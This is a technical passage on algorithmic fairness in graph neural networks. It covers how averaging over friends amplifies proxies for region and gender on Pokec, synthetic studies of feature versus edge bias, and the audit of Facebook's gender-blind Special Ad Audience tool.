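Suppose a hobby is slightly more popular in one region, so that a guess of a user's region based on it is right 56 percent of the time. By the accuracy formula used earlier for likes, its separation is 0.30 standard deviations. After averaging, the separation is 1.13, and the guess is right 71 percent of the time. The guess improves because the model now uses the share of 17 people, nearly all from the same region, who have that hobby, instead of the user's hobby alone.

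Other levels of homophily give very different results for the same 16 friends and the same hobby:

| Friends from the user's own group | Separation afterwards, relative to before | Correct guesses (56% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 71% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 65% |
| 60% | 1.0 | 56% |
| 50% | 0.24 | 51% |
| 44.5% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 62% |

In the last row, four fifths of a person's friends come from the other group, so the averages swap places, and a model can learn the swapped pattern just as easily. The averages hide a person's group only when friends are split almost evenly between the two groups.

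The break-even point follows from setting the factor to one:

$$h^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\left(\sqrt{d+1}+1\right)}$$

When each person has 4 friends, averaging strengthens a proxy once more than 65 percent of friends come from the same group. The threshold falls to 60 percent with 16 friends and below 55 percent with 100. On a network where people have hundreds of contacts, averaging therefore strengthens the proxy even if people only mildly prefer their own group.

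The fifth row shows gender on Pokec. Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, report that 44.5 percent of friendships on the full network join two users of the same gender. If friendships were random, that share would be at least 50 percent on average, whatever the size of the two groups, so Pokec users have a slight tendency to befriend the other gender. By the formula, averaging over 16 friends reduces the separation between men and women to about a fifth of its original size. This nearly erases a gender proxy, although averaging over the same friends makes a regional proxy much stronger.

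### Does the calculation explain the regional gap?

A simple model scores each user by a weighted sum of features, so the calculation applies to the score as well as to a hobby. If the scores follow bell curves and the cut-off lies midway between the two groups, the MLP's ΔSP of 3.8 on Pokec-z implies that the two regions' average scores differ by about 0.1 standard deviations. Multiplying that difference by 3.7 gives a predicted ΔSP of 14 for the GCN, and the prediction for Pokec-n is 12. The GCN's actual gaps were 9.9 and 9.6, so the calculation is right that they are larger than the MLP's but overestimates their size.

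A likely reason is the assumption that friends resemble each other only in their region. Real friends are often the same age, went to the same school and like the same music, so averaging cancels much less of their individual differences. If the 17 values in each average had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another within a region, the separation would grow 2.3 times instead of 3.7, and the predicted gaps would be about 9 and 8 points.

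That is close to what Dai and Wang measured, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the correlation of 0.1 is an assumption and a GCN learns new weights instead of reusing the MLP's. Still, the calculation shows that ΔSP can rise a good deal without the model giving any more weight to region, because averaging removes much of the individual variation that used to hide a small difference.

Loveland and colleagues stress that people also differ in their mix of friends. Someone who has moved from one region to the other may have most of their friends in the old one, and averaging will make this person look like a resident of the region they left. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) treats this as a problem of unfamiliar data, in which a model trained mostly on people with one kind of friendship circle has to make predictions about people with another. The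 paper's analysis shows that such differences can alter predictions for the groups differently. Pokec's sensitive homophily is 95 percent, so few users can be in this position, but they would be especially prone to the errors.

### Gender from profiles and from friends

Lim and colleagues wanted large networks in which friends are not alike, and predicting gender on Pokec was one of their test tasks. They did not study fairness, but their 2021 results are useful here because they show separately how well profiles and friendships predict gender. The table also includes Penn94, a Facebook network of 41,554 people at one American university, where 47 percent of friendships join two people of the same gender.

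| Information used to predict gender | Pokec | Penn94 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile features only | 62.4% | 73.6% |
| Known genders, spread between friends | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Known genders, spread between friends of friends | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Lists of friends only | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Profile features and lists of friends | 82.0% | 84.7% |

The models trained on half the users, with their genders provided, and the figures are accuracies on another quarter, held back for testing.

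Profile features alone predict gender rather poorly on Pokec, especially compared with the Facebook Likes and film ratings, probably because of which features were chosen. According to an earlier paper by the same group, *New Benchmarks for Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (Lim, Hohne and colleagues, 2021), the features come from profile information such as region, registration time and age. None of these has much to do with gender. Hobbies might predict it better. This could be tested with a version of the network in the dataset collection H2GB, which adds the hobby clubs that users joined, such as those for films or music.

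The lists of friends reveal far more, and adding the profile to them gains only 1.5 points. This is hard to explain given the low homophily. If a user's friends are about as likely to be men as women, it isn't obvious why knowing who they are should help.

LINK, the method in the fourth row, suggests an answer. It is a logistic regression with one column for each person on the network, containing 1 if the user is friends with that person and 0 otherwise. Training gives each column a weight. If 70 percent of Martin's friends with a known gender are women, LINK treats being friends with Martin as evidence of being a woman, even though Martin is a man. The information comes from Martin's other friends, who are two steps away from the user.

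### Why friends of friends give gender away

Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, also found weak gender homophily among American college students. They analysed Facebook networks at 97 co-educational colleges from September 2005, when the site was still mainly for students. At nearly all of the colleges, the share of same-gender friendships was close to what the numbers of men and women alone would produce.

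However, many more students had mostly female or mostly male friends than would be expected if everyone chose friends with the same probabilities. This excess variation was statistically significant at all 97 colleges. Altenburger and Ugander call it monophily, "love of one", because it is a preference for one gender regardless of one's own.

A preference of this kind makes a person's friends similar to one another without making them similar to that person. Let $q$ be the share of women among someone's friends, and suppose that it averages one half across the network. The chance that two of this person's friends have the same gender is $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Averaged over everyone, that is

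$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

So friends of friends are alike to the extent that preferences vary, even when direct friends are not alike at all.

The variation doesn't have to be large. At Amherst College, with 1,015 women and 1,017 men, Altenburger and Ugander estimated their index of monophily at 0.04 for both genders, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in $q$. By the formula, two friends of the same student then have the same gender 52 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

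But the evidence from many friends adds up, as it does with other weak proxies such as likes. In such a network, women make up on average 52 percent of the friends of a woman's friends and 48 percent of the friends of a man's friends. This 4-point difference is 0.4 standard deviations for each friend. With 16 friends whose preferences are known exactly, the separation is 1.6 standard deviations, enough to guess gender correctly 79 percent of the time. In practice, a model has to estimate those preferences from the friends who state their gender, so it will do somewhat worse. For students with a hundred friends, the guess would almost always be correct if the preferences were known exactly.

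Altenburger and Ugander confirmed the explanation in two ways. Across the colleges, methods that used friends' genders did better where homophily was stronger, while methods that used the genders of friends of friends did better where monophily was stronger. They also generated artificial networks with varied preferences but no homophily. In these networks, the genders of direct friends had no predictive value, but those of friends of friends still gave good predictions.

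Users can do very little about this kind of exposure. If someone leaves the gender field blank and befriends men and women equally, a model can still infer their gender from their friends' habits.

### What a second round of averaging does

The one-step calculation implies that averaging over friends nearly erases gender from Pokec profiles, and tests by Lim and colleagues support this for one step. An MLP on unaveraged profiles predicted gender correctly 62.4 percent of the time. The calculation would lower that to about 52 percent, and the simplified GCN of Wu and colleagues reached 53.6 percent after one round of averaging.

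After two rounds, the accuracy was back at 62.8 percent. The full GCN reached 75.5 percent, and it might have scored higher with better settings. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retested standard GNNs on 18 datasets, including Pokec, and concluded that poor settings had lowered many of the earlier scores.

Part of the recovery would happen even without monophily, because in the second round a user's own value comes back from each friend who averaged it in the first. If everyone has 16 friends, two rounds give the user's own value a weight of 1/17, each friend's value 2/289, and each of the 240 friends of friends 1/289. This assumes that no two of a user's friends are friends with each other, and on Pokec they usually aren't. The standard deviation of such an average is about 0.084 times that of the original values.

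Consider a network with no homophily in which half the people, men and women alike, have 80 percent women among their friends and the other half have 80 percent men. Direct friends have the same gender 50 percent of the time, and friends of friends 68 percent. Compare it with a network that also has no homophily but where everybody's friends are evenly mixed:

| Separation between men and women, relative to the raw feature | Everyone has mixed friends | Strong individual preferences |
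|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| After two rounds | 0.70 | 4.2 |

After one round, the two networks look identical. After two, the proxy in the second network is right 74 percent of the time, up from 56 percent. Preferences on Pokec are surely less extreme than in this example, but the two example networks have the same sensitive homophily, so no calculation based on that figure alone could tell them apart.

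A second round would separate the regions further, because 95 percent of friends come from the same region and so most friends of friends do too. Two rounds would make the separation nearly ten times as large, and the hobby that began at 56 percent would reach about 93 percent. Real friends are also similar in age and taste, which would reduce the effect considerably, as it did for one round.

Cong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairSample*, use a measure better suited to models with several layers. For a GCN with $K$ layers, they calculate how likely a $K$-step random walk is to end in the group where it started, and compare that with walks from outside the group. With one step, the measure is close to ordinary homophily. With two, it captures people like Martin, whose friends resemble one another but not him. Most work on fairness in networks has not taken this approach. *Structural Bias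 Beyond Homophily* (2026) observes that researchers still organize the subject around homophily, although several studies have found that real networks have a more complicated structure.

The second round makes gender easier to recover, but a GCN trained to predict field of work on Pokec won't necessarily treat men and women more unequally as a result. Whether the model relies on gender still depends largely on how much the field-of-work labels differ between men and women.

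## Synthetic networks with biased features, biased edges or both

Researchers disagree about whether people's features or their connections contribute more to the gaps between groups. This is hard to settle with Pokec, because region may shape both users' profiles and their friendships. In a synthetic network, researchers can choose whether the features, the edges, both or neither depend on a sensitive attribute. Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, compared all four combinations and concluded that most of the bias comes from features. One of their measures supports this, but the statistical parity gap for one of their two sensitive attributes suggests that edges contribute more.

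### The case for edges and the case for features

Jiang and colleagues call nodes' tendency to connect within their own group a major source of bias in what a GNN learns, though by their theorem it strengthens a proxy only if sensitive homophily is high enough. *EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) made a similar case with two synthetic networks of 500 men and 500 women. In the first, the two features differed strongly by gender but the edges were random, and a step of propagation brought the men's and women's features closer together. In the second, the features had the same distribution for both genders, but the edges depended on gender. The men with the highest values formed one community, the women with the lowest values another, and everyone else a third. After propagation, the features differed by gender.

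Edges can create a proxy in this way because they depend on both gender and the feature. Suppose the two special communities contain the top fifth of men and the bottom fifth of women, and averaging gives all members the mean of their community. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so these men get 1.4, the women in the other special community get −1.4, and everyone else gets 0. Averaging therefore moves the mean for all men from 0 to 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, and the mean for all women from 0 to −0.28.

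Random edges give only partial protection. People in that network had about two neighbours each. By the formula used earlier for Pokec, the accuracy of guessing gender from the features drops from 98 to 89 percent after one round of averaging.

More recent papers still identify edges as a source of bias. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) says researchers have repeatedly observed that sensitive attributes affect predictions through the graph even when the model's inputs exclude them. According to *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025), most work has nevertheless focused on bias in features.

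Ordinary features can act as proxies for protected traits. Guo, Chu and Li (2023), in *Fair Attribute Completion on Graph with Missing Attributes*, give the example of hobbies that roughly reveal gender, and treat edges as a separate source of unfairness. Song and Palanisamy put more weight on features and treat edges and propagation as mainly complementary, amplifying what the features already contain.

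Results on the German credit data conflict over whether repairing features or edges reduces bias more. Two teams each built a method that repairs both, then tested each repair alone. Dong and colleagues found that repairing only the edges reduced a GCN's ΔSP more than repairing only the features. Song and Palanisamy found that repairing only the features reduced it from 31.4 to 5.9 points, while repairing only the edges reduced it to 25.7.

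These tests compare repair methods as much as they compare sources of bias. Song and Palanisamy mention that their method removes only a small portion of the German edges, so it is unsurprising that the edge removal achieved little. The 25.7 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. And because the German edges were created by comparing clients' features, it is odd to ask whether the features or the edges cause the bias.

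### How the four networks were built

Song and Palanisamy generated 2,500 people with two sensitive attributes, a "major" one that is the main concern of an analysis and a "minor" one that is of secondary concern. Their example is race and age in criminal risk assessment. Each attribute divides people into a minority and a majority.

The biased features are six numbers per person, three for each attribute. Taking three features together, the two groups' averages are 23 standard deviations apart for one attribute and 30 for the other. By comparison, all the Facebook Likes together separated men from women by about 2.1 standard deviations. Even the least revealing of the six features would, on its own, identify a person's group correctly 98 percent of the time. The unbiased features follow the same distribution for everyone.

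The biased edges form two blocks, one of 500 people and one of 2,000. The chance of an edge between two people is 0.5 percent if they are in the same block and one in ten million if they are in different blocks, so the blocks are practically separate networks. The minority makes up 60 percent of the small block for both attributes, but only 10 percent of the large block for one attribute and 20 percent for the other. For the unbiased edges, the researchers placed people at random points and linked those who were close together.

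| Share of edges within one group | Major attribute | Minor attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 68% | 60% |
| Biased edges | 80% | 67% |
| Unbiased edges | 65% | 57% |

(The published homophily figures fit the recipe for the data only if the names "major" and "minor" are swapped in one of the two places. The names here follow the results.)

The researchers trained a GCN without ReLU on a tenth of the people, leaving out both sensitive columns, then tested it on eight tenths and averaged the results over ten runs. They describe how they generated the features and edges but not the labels, so the label gap is unknown, which makes any ΔSP hard to interpret.

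### Distance correlation

Song and Palanisamy used distance correlation to measure, in a single number, how closely six features are related to two sensitive attributes. Distance correlation compares pairs of people. If people with very different features also tend to differ in their sensitive attributes, the features carry information about those attributes.

Let $a_{kl}$ be the distance between the features of persons $k$ and $l$. From each distance, subtract the average for $k$ and the average for $l$, then add back the overall average:

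$$A_{kl} = a_{kl} - \bar{a}_{k\cdot} - \bar{a}_{\cdot l} + \bar{a}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Doing the same with the distances between sensitive attributes gives $B_{kl}$. Distance covariance is the average product of the two over all pairs, and distance correlation rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{V}^2(X,S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^2(X,S) = \frac{\mathcal{V}^2(X,S)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{V}^2(X,X)\,\mathcal{V}^2(S,S)}}$$

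Unlike the Pearson correlation, the distance correlation is zero only if features and attributes are completely unrelated, so it also detects features that reveal an attribute only in combination. In the earlier example, where renting and having a telephone revealed gender only together, it is 0.28. Someone who knew both features could guess gender every time, so the distance correlation doesn't measure the share of information that leaks.

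With the biased features, deleting the sensitive columns lowered the distance correlation between the data and the two sensitive attributes only from 72.76 to 72.68 percent. Fairness through blindness has almost no effect when the remaining features are such strong proxies. With the unbiased features, the same deletion lowered the correlation from 29.5 to 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.5 percent is probably there because a finite sample gives a value above zero even for unrelated data.

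### What the model predicted

| | Features biased | Edges biased | Both biased | Neither biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔSP, minor attribute | 29.2 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| ΔSP, major attribute | 15.4 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 10.5 |
| ΔEO, minor attribute | 36.2 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| ΔEO, major attribute | 8.9 | 42.8 | 18.7 | 12.6 |
| Distance correlation of predictions with both attributes (%) | 26.8 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 12.6 |

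Song and Palanisamy base their conclusion on the last row. Compared with the network with unbiased features and edges, biased features raised the distance correlation by 14.2 points and biased edges raised it by 4.4. (The paper prints 4.14, apparently by mistake.) By this measure, features do contribute about three times as much as edges.

The ΔSP gaps are less clear. For the minor attribute, features alone produced a larger gap than edges alone, 29.2 points compared with 11.9. For the major attribute, edges alone produced the larger gap, 35.9 points compared with 15.4. Averaged over the two attributes, ΔSP is 22 points with biased features and 24 with biased edges. Song and Palanisamy note the discrepancy and prefer distance correlation because it handles both attributes together. That is a reasonable way to summarise a dataset, but biased edges did more harm than biased features to someone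 in the minority of the major attribute.

The comparison also depends on how strongly the researchers biased the features and the edges. Their features revealed both attributes almost perfectly, unlike real hobbies and likes. Their edges were only mildly biased, with sensitive homophily 12 points above chance for the major attribute and 7 for the minor one, compared with 41 for region on Pokec-z. With weaker proxies and edges like Pokec's, the same experiment might well have favoured edges on every measure.

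Even the network with neither bias had gaps of 6.0 and 10.5 points. If predictions were unrelated to the groups, the gaps would average about 2 points in a test set of this size, so something in the data still distinguished the groups. Averaging may have magnified chance differences between them.

### How edges alone can open a gap

The 35.9-point gap with unbiased features is puzzling at first, because averaging can strengthen a proxy but these features contained none. The researchers also generated the edges without using the features, unlike Dong and colleagues.

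The number of neighbours may be part of the answer. By the recipe, people in the small block have 2.5 neighbours on average and those in the large block have 10. An average over fewer people varies more, so it is more likely to cross a cut-off far from the mean. Suppose the model gives a positive prediction when a person's average score exceeds the mean by more than half the standard deviation of the original scores. About 17 percent of the small block would get a positive prediction, compared with 5 percent of the large block. For the major attribute, 60 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority are in the small block, so the two groups' rates of positive predictions would differ by about 6 percentage points. The number of neighbours can therefore produce a gap even if features are unrelated to group. Chance differences between the blocks could add to the gap if they matched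 the labels.

So the "biased edges" in this experiment differ from the unbiased ones in more than homophily. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* shows how to separate such properties by generating more than a thousand networks for each use case and systematically varying homophily and other aspects of their structure. It studied edge prediction in undirected networks with only two groups, but the same approach would suit predictions about people. Song and Palanisamy used one biased and one unbiased version of the features and of the edges, which is enough to show that both matter but not to rank them in general.

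### Inferring the attributes from the published data

Song and Palanisamy also tested how well an outsider could infer the sensitive attributes. In their scenario, an organisation publishes features, edges and labels without the sensitive columns. An attacker who already knows the attribute for 0.3 to 20 percent of the 2,500 people (roughly 8 to 500) trains a one-layer GCN on them and uses it to infer the attribute for everyone else.

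In all four networks, a very small number of known cases was enough to infer the rest with some success. The attack was most successful when features and edges were both biased, and somewhat less successful when only the features were. When the features were unbiased, biased edges made little difference. The researchers take this as further evidence that edges leak less than features.

However, the attack probably understates what the biased edges reveal, because it uses a GCN. A GCN combines the features of neighbours, so if those features are uninformative, it can hardly distinguish the blocks. An attacker could find the blocks directly, since practically no edges join them. For the major attribute, guessing "minority" for everyone in the small block and "majority" for everyone else would be right for 60 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority, an average of 75 percent. For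 the minor attribute, the average would be 66 percent. On the real Pokec network, too, lists of friends predicted gender much better than averaged profiles did.

### Training on features alone or edges alone

Researchers can't switch off a bias in real data, but they can withhold part of the data from the model. In *The Devil is in the Data*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models in three ways on three datasets: the German credit data, Recidivism (defendants released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute) and NBA (basketball players, with nationality as the sensitive attribute). One model used the full data. The features-only model was an MLP, which ignored the edges. The edges-only model was a GCN with every feature of every person set to 1.

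Training on either part alone gave a smaller ΔSP and lower accuracy than training on the full data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model inherits only the bias in the part of the data it is trained on. *Toward Fair Graph Neural Networks Via Dual-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern on Pokec-z, Credit and the bail data.

A small ΔSP can mean that a model has learned very little, as with the Wikidata GCN that probably labeled nearly everyone a politician. The two smaller gaps therefore may not measure the contributions of features and edges.

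The edges-only model is especially weak. If every feature is 1, averaging over neighbours also gives 1 for everybody, and the model learns nothing. The published GCN learns slightly more because its scaling depends on how many connections people have. For example, if a person has three friends who have no other friends, that person's value after propagation is 1.31 and each friend's is 0.85. The model can therefore distinguish well-connected people from others, but it has no direct information about who is connected to whom. On Pokec, it would miss nearly all of what friendships reveal about region. When Dai and Wang gave an MLP a proper description of each user's network position, its gap grew considerably.

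The edges-only model has a small gap mostly because it can learn little from the edges, so the gap is weak evidence that edges contribute little.

### Why the gap does not split into two shares

Even perfect experiments could not divide the gap into a part from features and a part from edges, because the effect of each depends on the other. The minor attribute in the two-by-two experiment is a striking example:

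| Change in ΔSP, minor attribute | Other part unbiased | Other part biased |
|---|---|---|
| Making the features biased | +23.2 | −0.3 |
| Making the edges biased | +5.9 | −17.6 |

If the effects of biased features and biased edges were additive, the two numbers in each row would be equal. Instead, biased edges widened the gap when the features were unbiased and narrowed it by 17.6 points when the features were biased. The share of the gap attributed to features is therefore either large or slightly negative, depending on the comparison. Without a description of the labels, it's hard to explain why the gap for this attribute was so much smaller with both biases than with biased features alone.

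Usually, though, edges amplify what features reveal. In the Pokec example, averaging a hobby over friends raised the accuracy of guessing a user's region from 56 to 71 percent. A model that makes positive predictions from the averaged hobby, with the cut-off midway between the regions' averages, would have a ΔSP of 42 points. If the hobby were equally popular in both regions, the gap would be zero. If its popularity still differed but friendships did not depend on region, the gap would be 3 points. Correcting the feature therefore eliminates 42 points and correcting the edges eliminates 39, so the shares attributed to each add up to nearly twice the gap.

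Loveland and colleagues found this kind of interaction in synthetic networks with no label gap and high sensitive homophily. They gradually weakened the link between the features and the sensitive attribute. When the link was at a quarter of its full strength, the gaps of models that average over neighbours were unchanged or only a couple of points smaller.

A rough calculation suggests why. Their networks had 20 neighbours per person. If 90 percent of these came from the person's own group and the features had a standard deviation of 1, weakening the link between features and group to a quarter of its strength would lower the accuracy of guessing the group from 92 to 64 percent before averaging over neighbours, but only from 100 to 90 percent afterwards. Someone who tested the weakened features without the network would think they had solved most of the problem.

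Li and colleagues assume a limit on such interactions. In the proof for their method, the information that a combined model holds about the sensitive attribute is at most the sum of what the features-only and edges-only models hold:

$$I(Z;S) \le I(Z_{\text{fea}};S) + I(Z_{\text{str}};S)$$

This is true if features and edges are independent of each other within each group, but not in general. For example, men who play chess might have many friends and other men few, while for women it is the reverse. If half of each gender plays chess, gender can't be predicted from either chess or the number of friends alone, so both terms on the right are zero, but it can be predicted perfectly from the two together.

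*Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (2024) accounts for this by treating the interaction between features and edges as a separate category, alongside feature bias and edge bias. Researchers can still use experiments to answer narrower questions, such as how much the gap would shrink if a company deleted certain features and left the network unchanged. The answer applies only to that network at its current level of edge bias.

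## Facebook audiences built without gender, age or postcode

In 2019 Facebook removed gender, age, postcode and several other profile fields from the inputs of a tool that selects audiences for ads. It kept the original version running too, so outsiders could measure the effect of the deletion, which was very small. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions a list of men. More than 99 percent of the people reached by an ad were men when it used the original version's audience, compared with more than 95 percent when it used the new version's.

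### How a lookalike audience works

To find more customers like its current ones, an advertiser uploads a list of their names, email addresses, phone numbers or similar details, and Facebook matches the list to user accounts. The advertiser then chooses a country and an audience size, from 1 to 10 percent of the country's population. Facebook's tool returns that many users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. In the United States, the smallest size is 2.3 million users. Facebook called the result a Lookalike Audience. It did not publish which data the tool compares, and its documentation gave only demographic information and interests as examples.

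In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook's audience-building tool could no longer consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, postcode or the profile field "interested in" for housing, employment or credit ads. Facebook named this version Special Ad Audience and said it relied on similarities in online behaviour and activity. Dwork and colleagues had warned in 2011 that such activity can reveal the information in deleted profile fields.

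The settlement also let the tool keep using country, region, profession and field of study. Profession and field of study can be strong proxies for gender, as they would be among the psychologists and computer scientists in the Twitter data.

### Lists with a known mix of men and women

Sapiezynski and colleagues needed lists with a known make-up, so they used New York's public voter records, which state each voter's gender and age. They drew lists of 10,000 voters with different shares of men, from 0% to 100%, and had Facebook build a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each list, both at the smallest size available.

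Facebook does not tell advertisers who is in an audience, but it does report the gender and age of the people who were shown an ad. The researchers therefore ran the same ad, for Google's search engine, to every audience. They did not use a real job or housing ad because Facebook automatically recognises these and would not have allowed one to run with an ordinary Lookalike audience. Facebook did not check whether ads declared as belonging to a restricted category really did, so the researchers could declare the neutral ad as one. According to Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), the published version of the study, the experiment ran from October 20 to December 15, 2019, several weeks after Facebook's deadline for making the change.

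| People on the uploaded list | Reached through Lookalike | Reached through Special Ad |
|---|---|---|
| All men | over 99% men | over 95% men |
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |

Elsewhere the study gives the Lookalike figure for women as over 97 percent. Switching from a list of women to a list of men raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the protected inputs and 86 without them, so removing those inputs left about nine tenths of the effect. For some of the mixed lists, the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant.

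These figures describe the people who saw the ad, so they also reflect delivery, the step in which Facebook chooses which members of an audience to show an ad to. A Lookalike audience built from a list with equal numbers of men and women reached about 70 percent men. If that audience was evenly mixed, delivery multiplied the odds of reaching a man by 7/3. Dividing the odds in the other results by the same factor gives Special Ad audiences of about 89 percent men from the male list and 96 percent women from the female list. The share of men then differs by 85 points between the two Special Ad audiences and by 96 points between the Lookalike audiences, so delivery hardly affects the comparison.

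Age gave a similar result. From a list of voters aged 18 to 24, the people reached had an average age of about 22. From a list of voters aged 65 and over, the average was about 63 with the Lookalike audience and 57 with the Special Ad audience, which is the clearest sign in the age tests that the deletion did something. (Facebook reports only age brackets, so the researchers calculated these averages from the midpoints.)

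An audience's age mix can differ from that of the list it was built from. One list was 20 percent people aged 65 or over and 80 percent people aged 18 to 24. Of the people reached by an ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience, 85 percent were 18 to 24, 14 percent were 25 to 34 and almost none were over 65. Ad delivery may have favoured younger people, or the tool may have selected people who resembled the majority of the list.

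### Why weak proxies are enough

The remaining data may reveal a user's gender much less than 95 percent of the time, because the tool selects only the 1 percent of users most similar to the list.

Suppose that half of all users are men, that similarity to an all-male list follows a bell curve in each gender, and that men score one standard deviation higher on average. Someone who guessed each user's gender from this score would be right 69 percent of the time. But very high scores are much rarer among women:

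| Share of users selected | Men among those selected |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 50% | 69% |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 87% |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 95% |

So a separation of about one standard deviation between men and women would be enough to explain the audit's result for the male list. The Facebook Likes that Kosinski and colleagues studied separated them by about twice as much.

When a model selects very few people, the statistical parity gap can be small even if the disparity is large. In the last row, the tool selects 1.9 percent of men and 0.1 percent of women, so ΔSP is only 1.8 points, although a man is 18 times as likely as a woman to be in the audience. In such cases, the ratio between the two rates, which the 80 percent rule of US employment law uses, is more informative than the difference.

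### Measuring race without running an ad

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured racial skew from audience sizes. Advertisers can combine audiences or exclude one from another, and Facebook estimates how many people an ad could reach in a day.

The researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which include race. For example, they built an audience from a list of 10,000 white voters, then checked how much it overlapped with a separate reference list of 900,000 white voters. In one illustration, an ad could reach 81,000 active users on the reference list and 397,000 people in the audience. Excluding the reference list reduced the audience to 360,000, so the overlap was 37,000 people, or 46 percent of the active users on the reference list. The researchers repeated this with a reference list of Black voters and did the same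 for political parties.

| People on the uploaded list | Lookalike: same group included | Lookalike: other group included | Special Ad: same group included | Special Ad: other group included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 61.0% | 16.0% | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | 42.0% | 16.9% | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | 51.6% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | 50.0% | 28.1% | 47.0% | 25.0% |

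Black voters were 3.8 times as likely as white voters to be included in the audience built from the Black list when the tool used the protected inputs, and 5.1 times as likely with the Special Ad tool, which leaves them out. For the white list, the corresponding ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.4. Repeat tests with other random lists showed no significant difference between the tools for white voters. For Black voters, the Special Ad audiences were more skewed, by a small but significant amount. The ratios for the political parties barely changed.

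This is better evidence than the gender test in one respect, because no ad ran and so delivery cannot have influenced the result. It also directly tests the effect of deleting postcodes, which can reveal a person's race in American cities because neighbourhoods are segregated. Either other data contained much the same information or the tool had never relied heavily on postcodes.

However, the reference lists cover only voters in North Carolina, while the audiences come from the whole country. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not know the race of most audience members and call the result suggestive. The overlaps show that location still mattered a good deal. If the tool ignored both location and race, an audience of 1 percent of the US population would contain about 1 percent of either reference list, and every overlap in the table is at least ten times that. The settlement allowed the tool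 to use region, but all the voters lived in the same state, so the state alone cannot explain why the tool favoured one race over the other.

### An employer looking for similar people

Randomly chosen voters of the same gender share little else besides their state and being registered to vote, so a tool that looks for common qualities will mostly pick up gender. The list takes the place of labels, and recoverable gender makes scores most unequal when everyone on the list is of one gender. A real list of customers or employees is usually more mixed in gender, and its members have other things in common.

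Sapiezynski and colleagues also tried a realistic list of Facebook employees. They generated every combination of two to five letters followed by "@fb.com", about 12 million addresses, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. For comparison, they made a second list of 11,000 users from random US phone numbers. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and ran the same generic job ad to both audiences.

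Men made up 88 percent of the people the ad reached through the employee list and 54 percent of those it reached through the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent through the employee list and 15 percent through the random one. According to Facebook, 63 percent of its employees were men, so the result was much more skewed than the workforce. Selecting only the most similar 1 percent of people would tend to exaggerate a skew. The people with matching addresses may also have differed from the workforce as a whole, and the tool could still use profession. The result comes from a single employer, and the study does not claim that others would see a skew of the same size.

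Ad delivery can create a large gender gap even when the audience is balanced. The researchers ran three job ads to the same Special Ad audience, built from random users. Men made up 54 percent of the people reached by a generic ad, 66 percent for an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence, and 28 percent for an ad for supermarket jobs. Because the audience was the same, the 38-point difference between the last two ads came from how Facebook delivered them.

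### What the comparison shows about proxies

If Facebook removed the fields it agreed to remove, the remaining data must contain proxies strong enough to recreate most of the skew. Sapiezynski and colleagues believe that Facebook did comply, and they present the result as a natural consequence of how such systems work. They cannot say which data acted as proxies. Browsing habits, pages liked, profession and field of study are all plausible, and an advertiser cannot switch them off individually.

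The study also cannot show whether friendships influenced the audiences. Facebook has a very large friendship network, and friends of friends reveal gender well on some networks. But the company described the tool in terms of behaviour and activity, and nobody outside it knows whether the model used friendship edges or averaged features over them as a GNN does. The audit therefore provides evidence about proxies on a real social platform, but not about whether propagation strengthens them.

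The audit also does not show how often the tool was wrong. There is no true answer to who resembles a list of voters, so an equal opportunity gap has no meaning here. It would have meaning for a job ad if researchers knew which users were qualified, but the employee test did not measure qualifications.

### The 2022 settlement

On June 21, 2022, the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three complaints: that Meta let advertisers choose audiences by protected traits, that its lookalike tool found similar users partly by those traits, and that its delivery system used them to decide who in an audience would see an ad.

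In the second complaint, the Department treated Lookalike Audience and Special Ad Audience as two names for one tool and alleged that its algorithm considered race, religion and sex. If the version without the protected fields still considered these traits, the skew found in the audit would not have come only from proxies. The case never went to trial, so no court determined which data the tool used. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *Meta Settles Lawsuit over Discrimination in Housing Advertising Tool* (2022), and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

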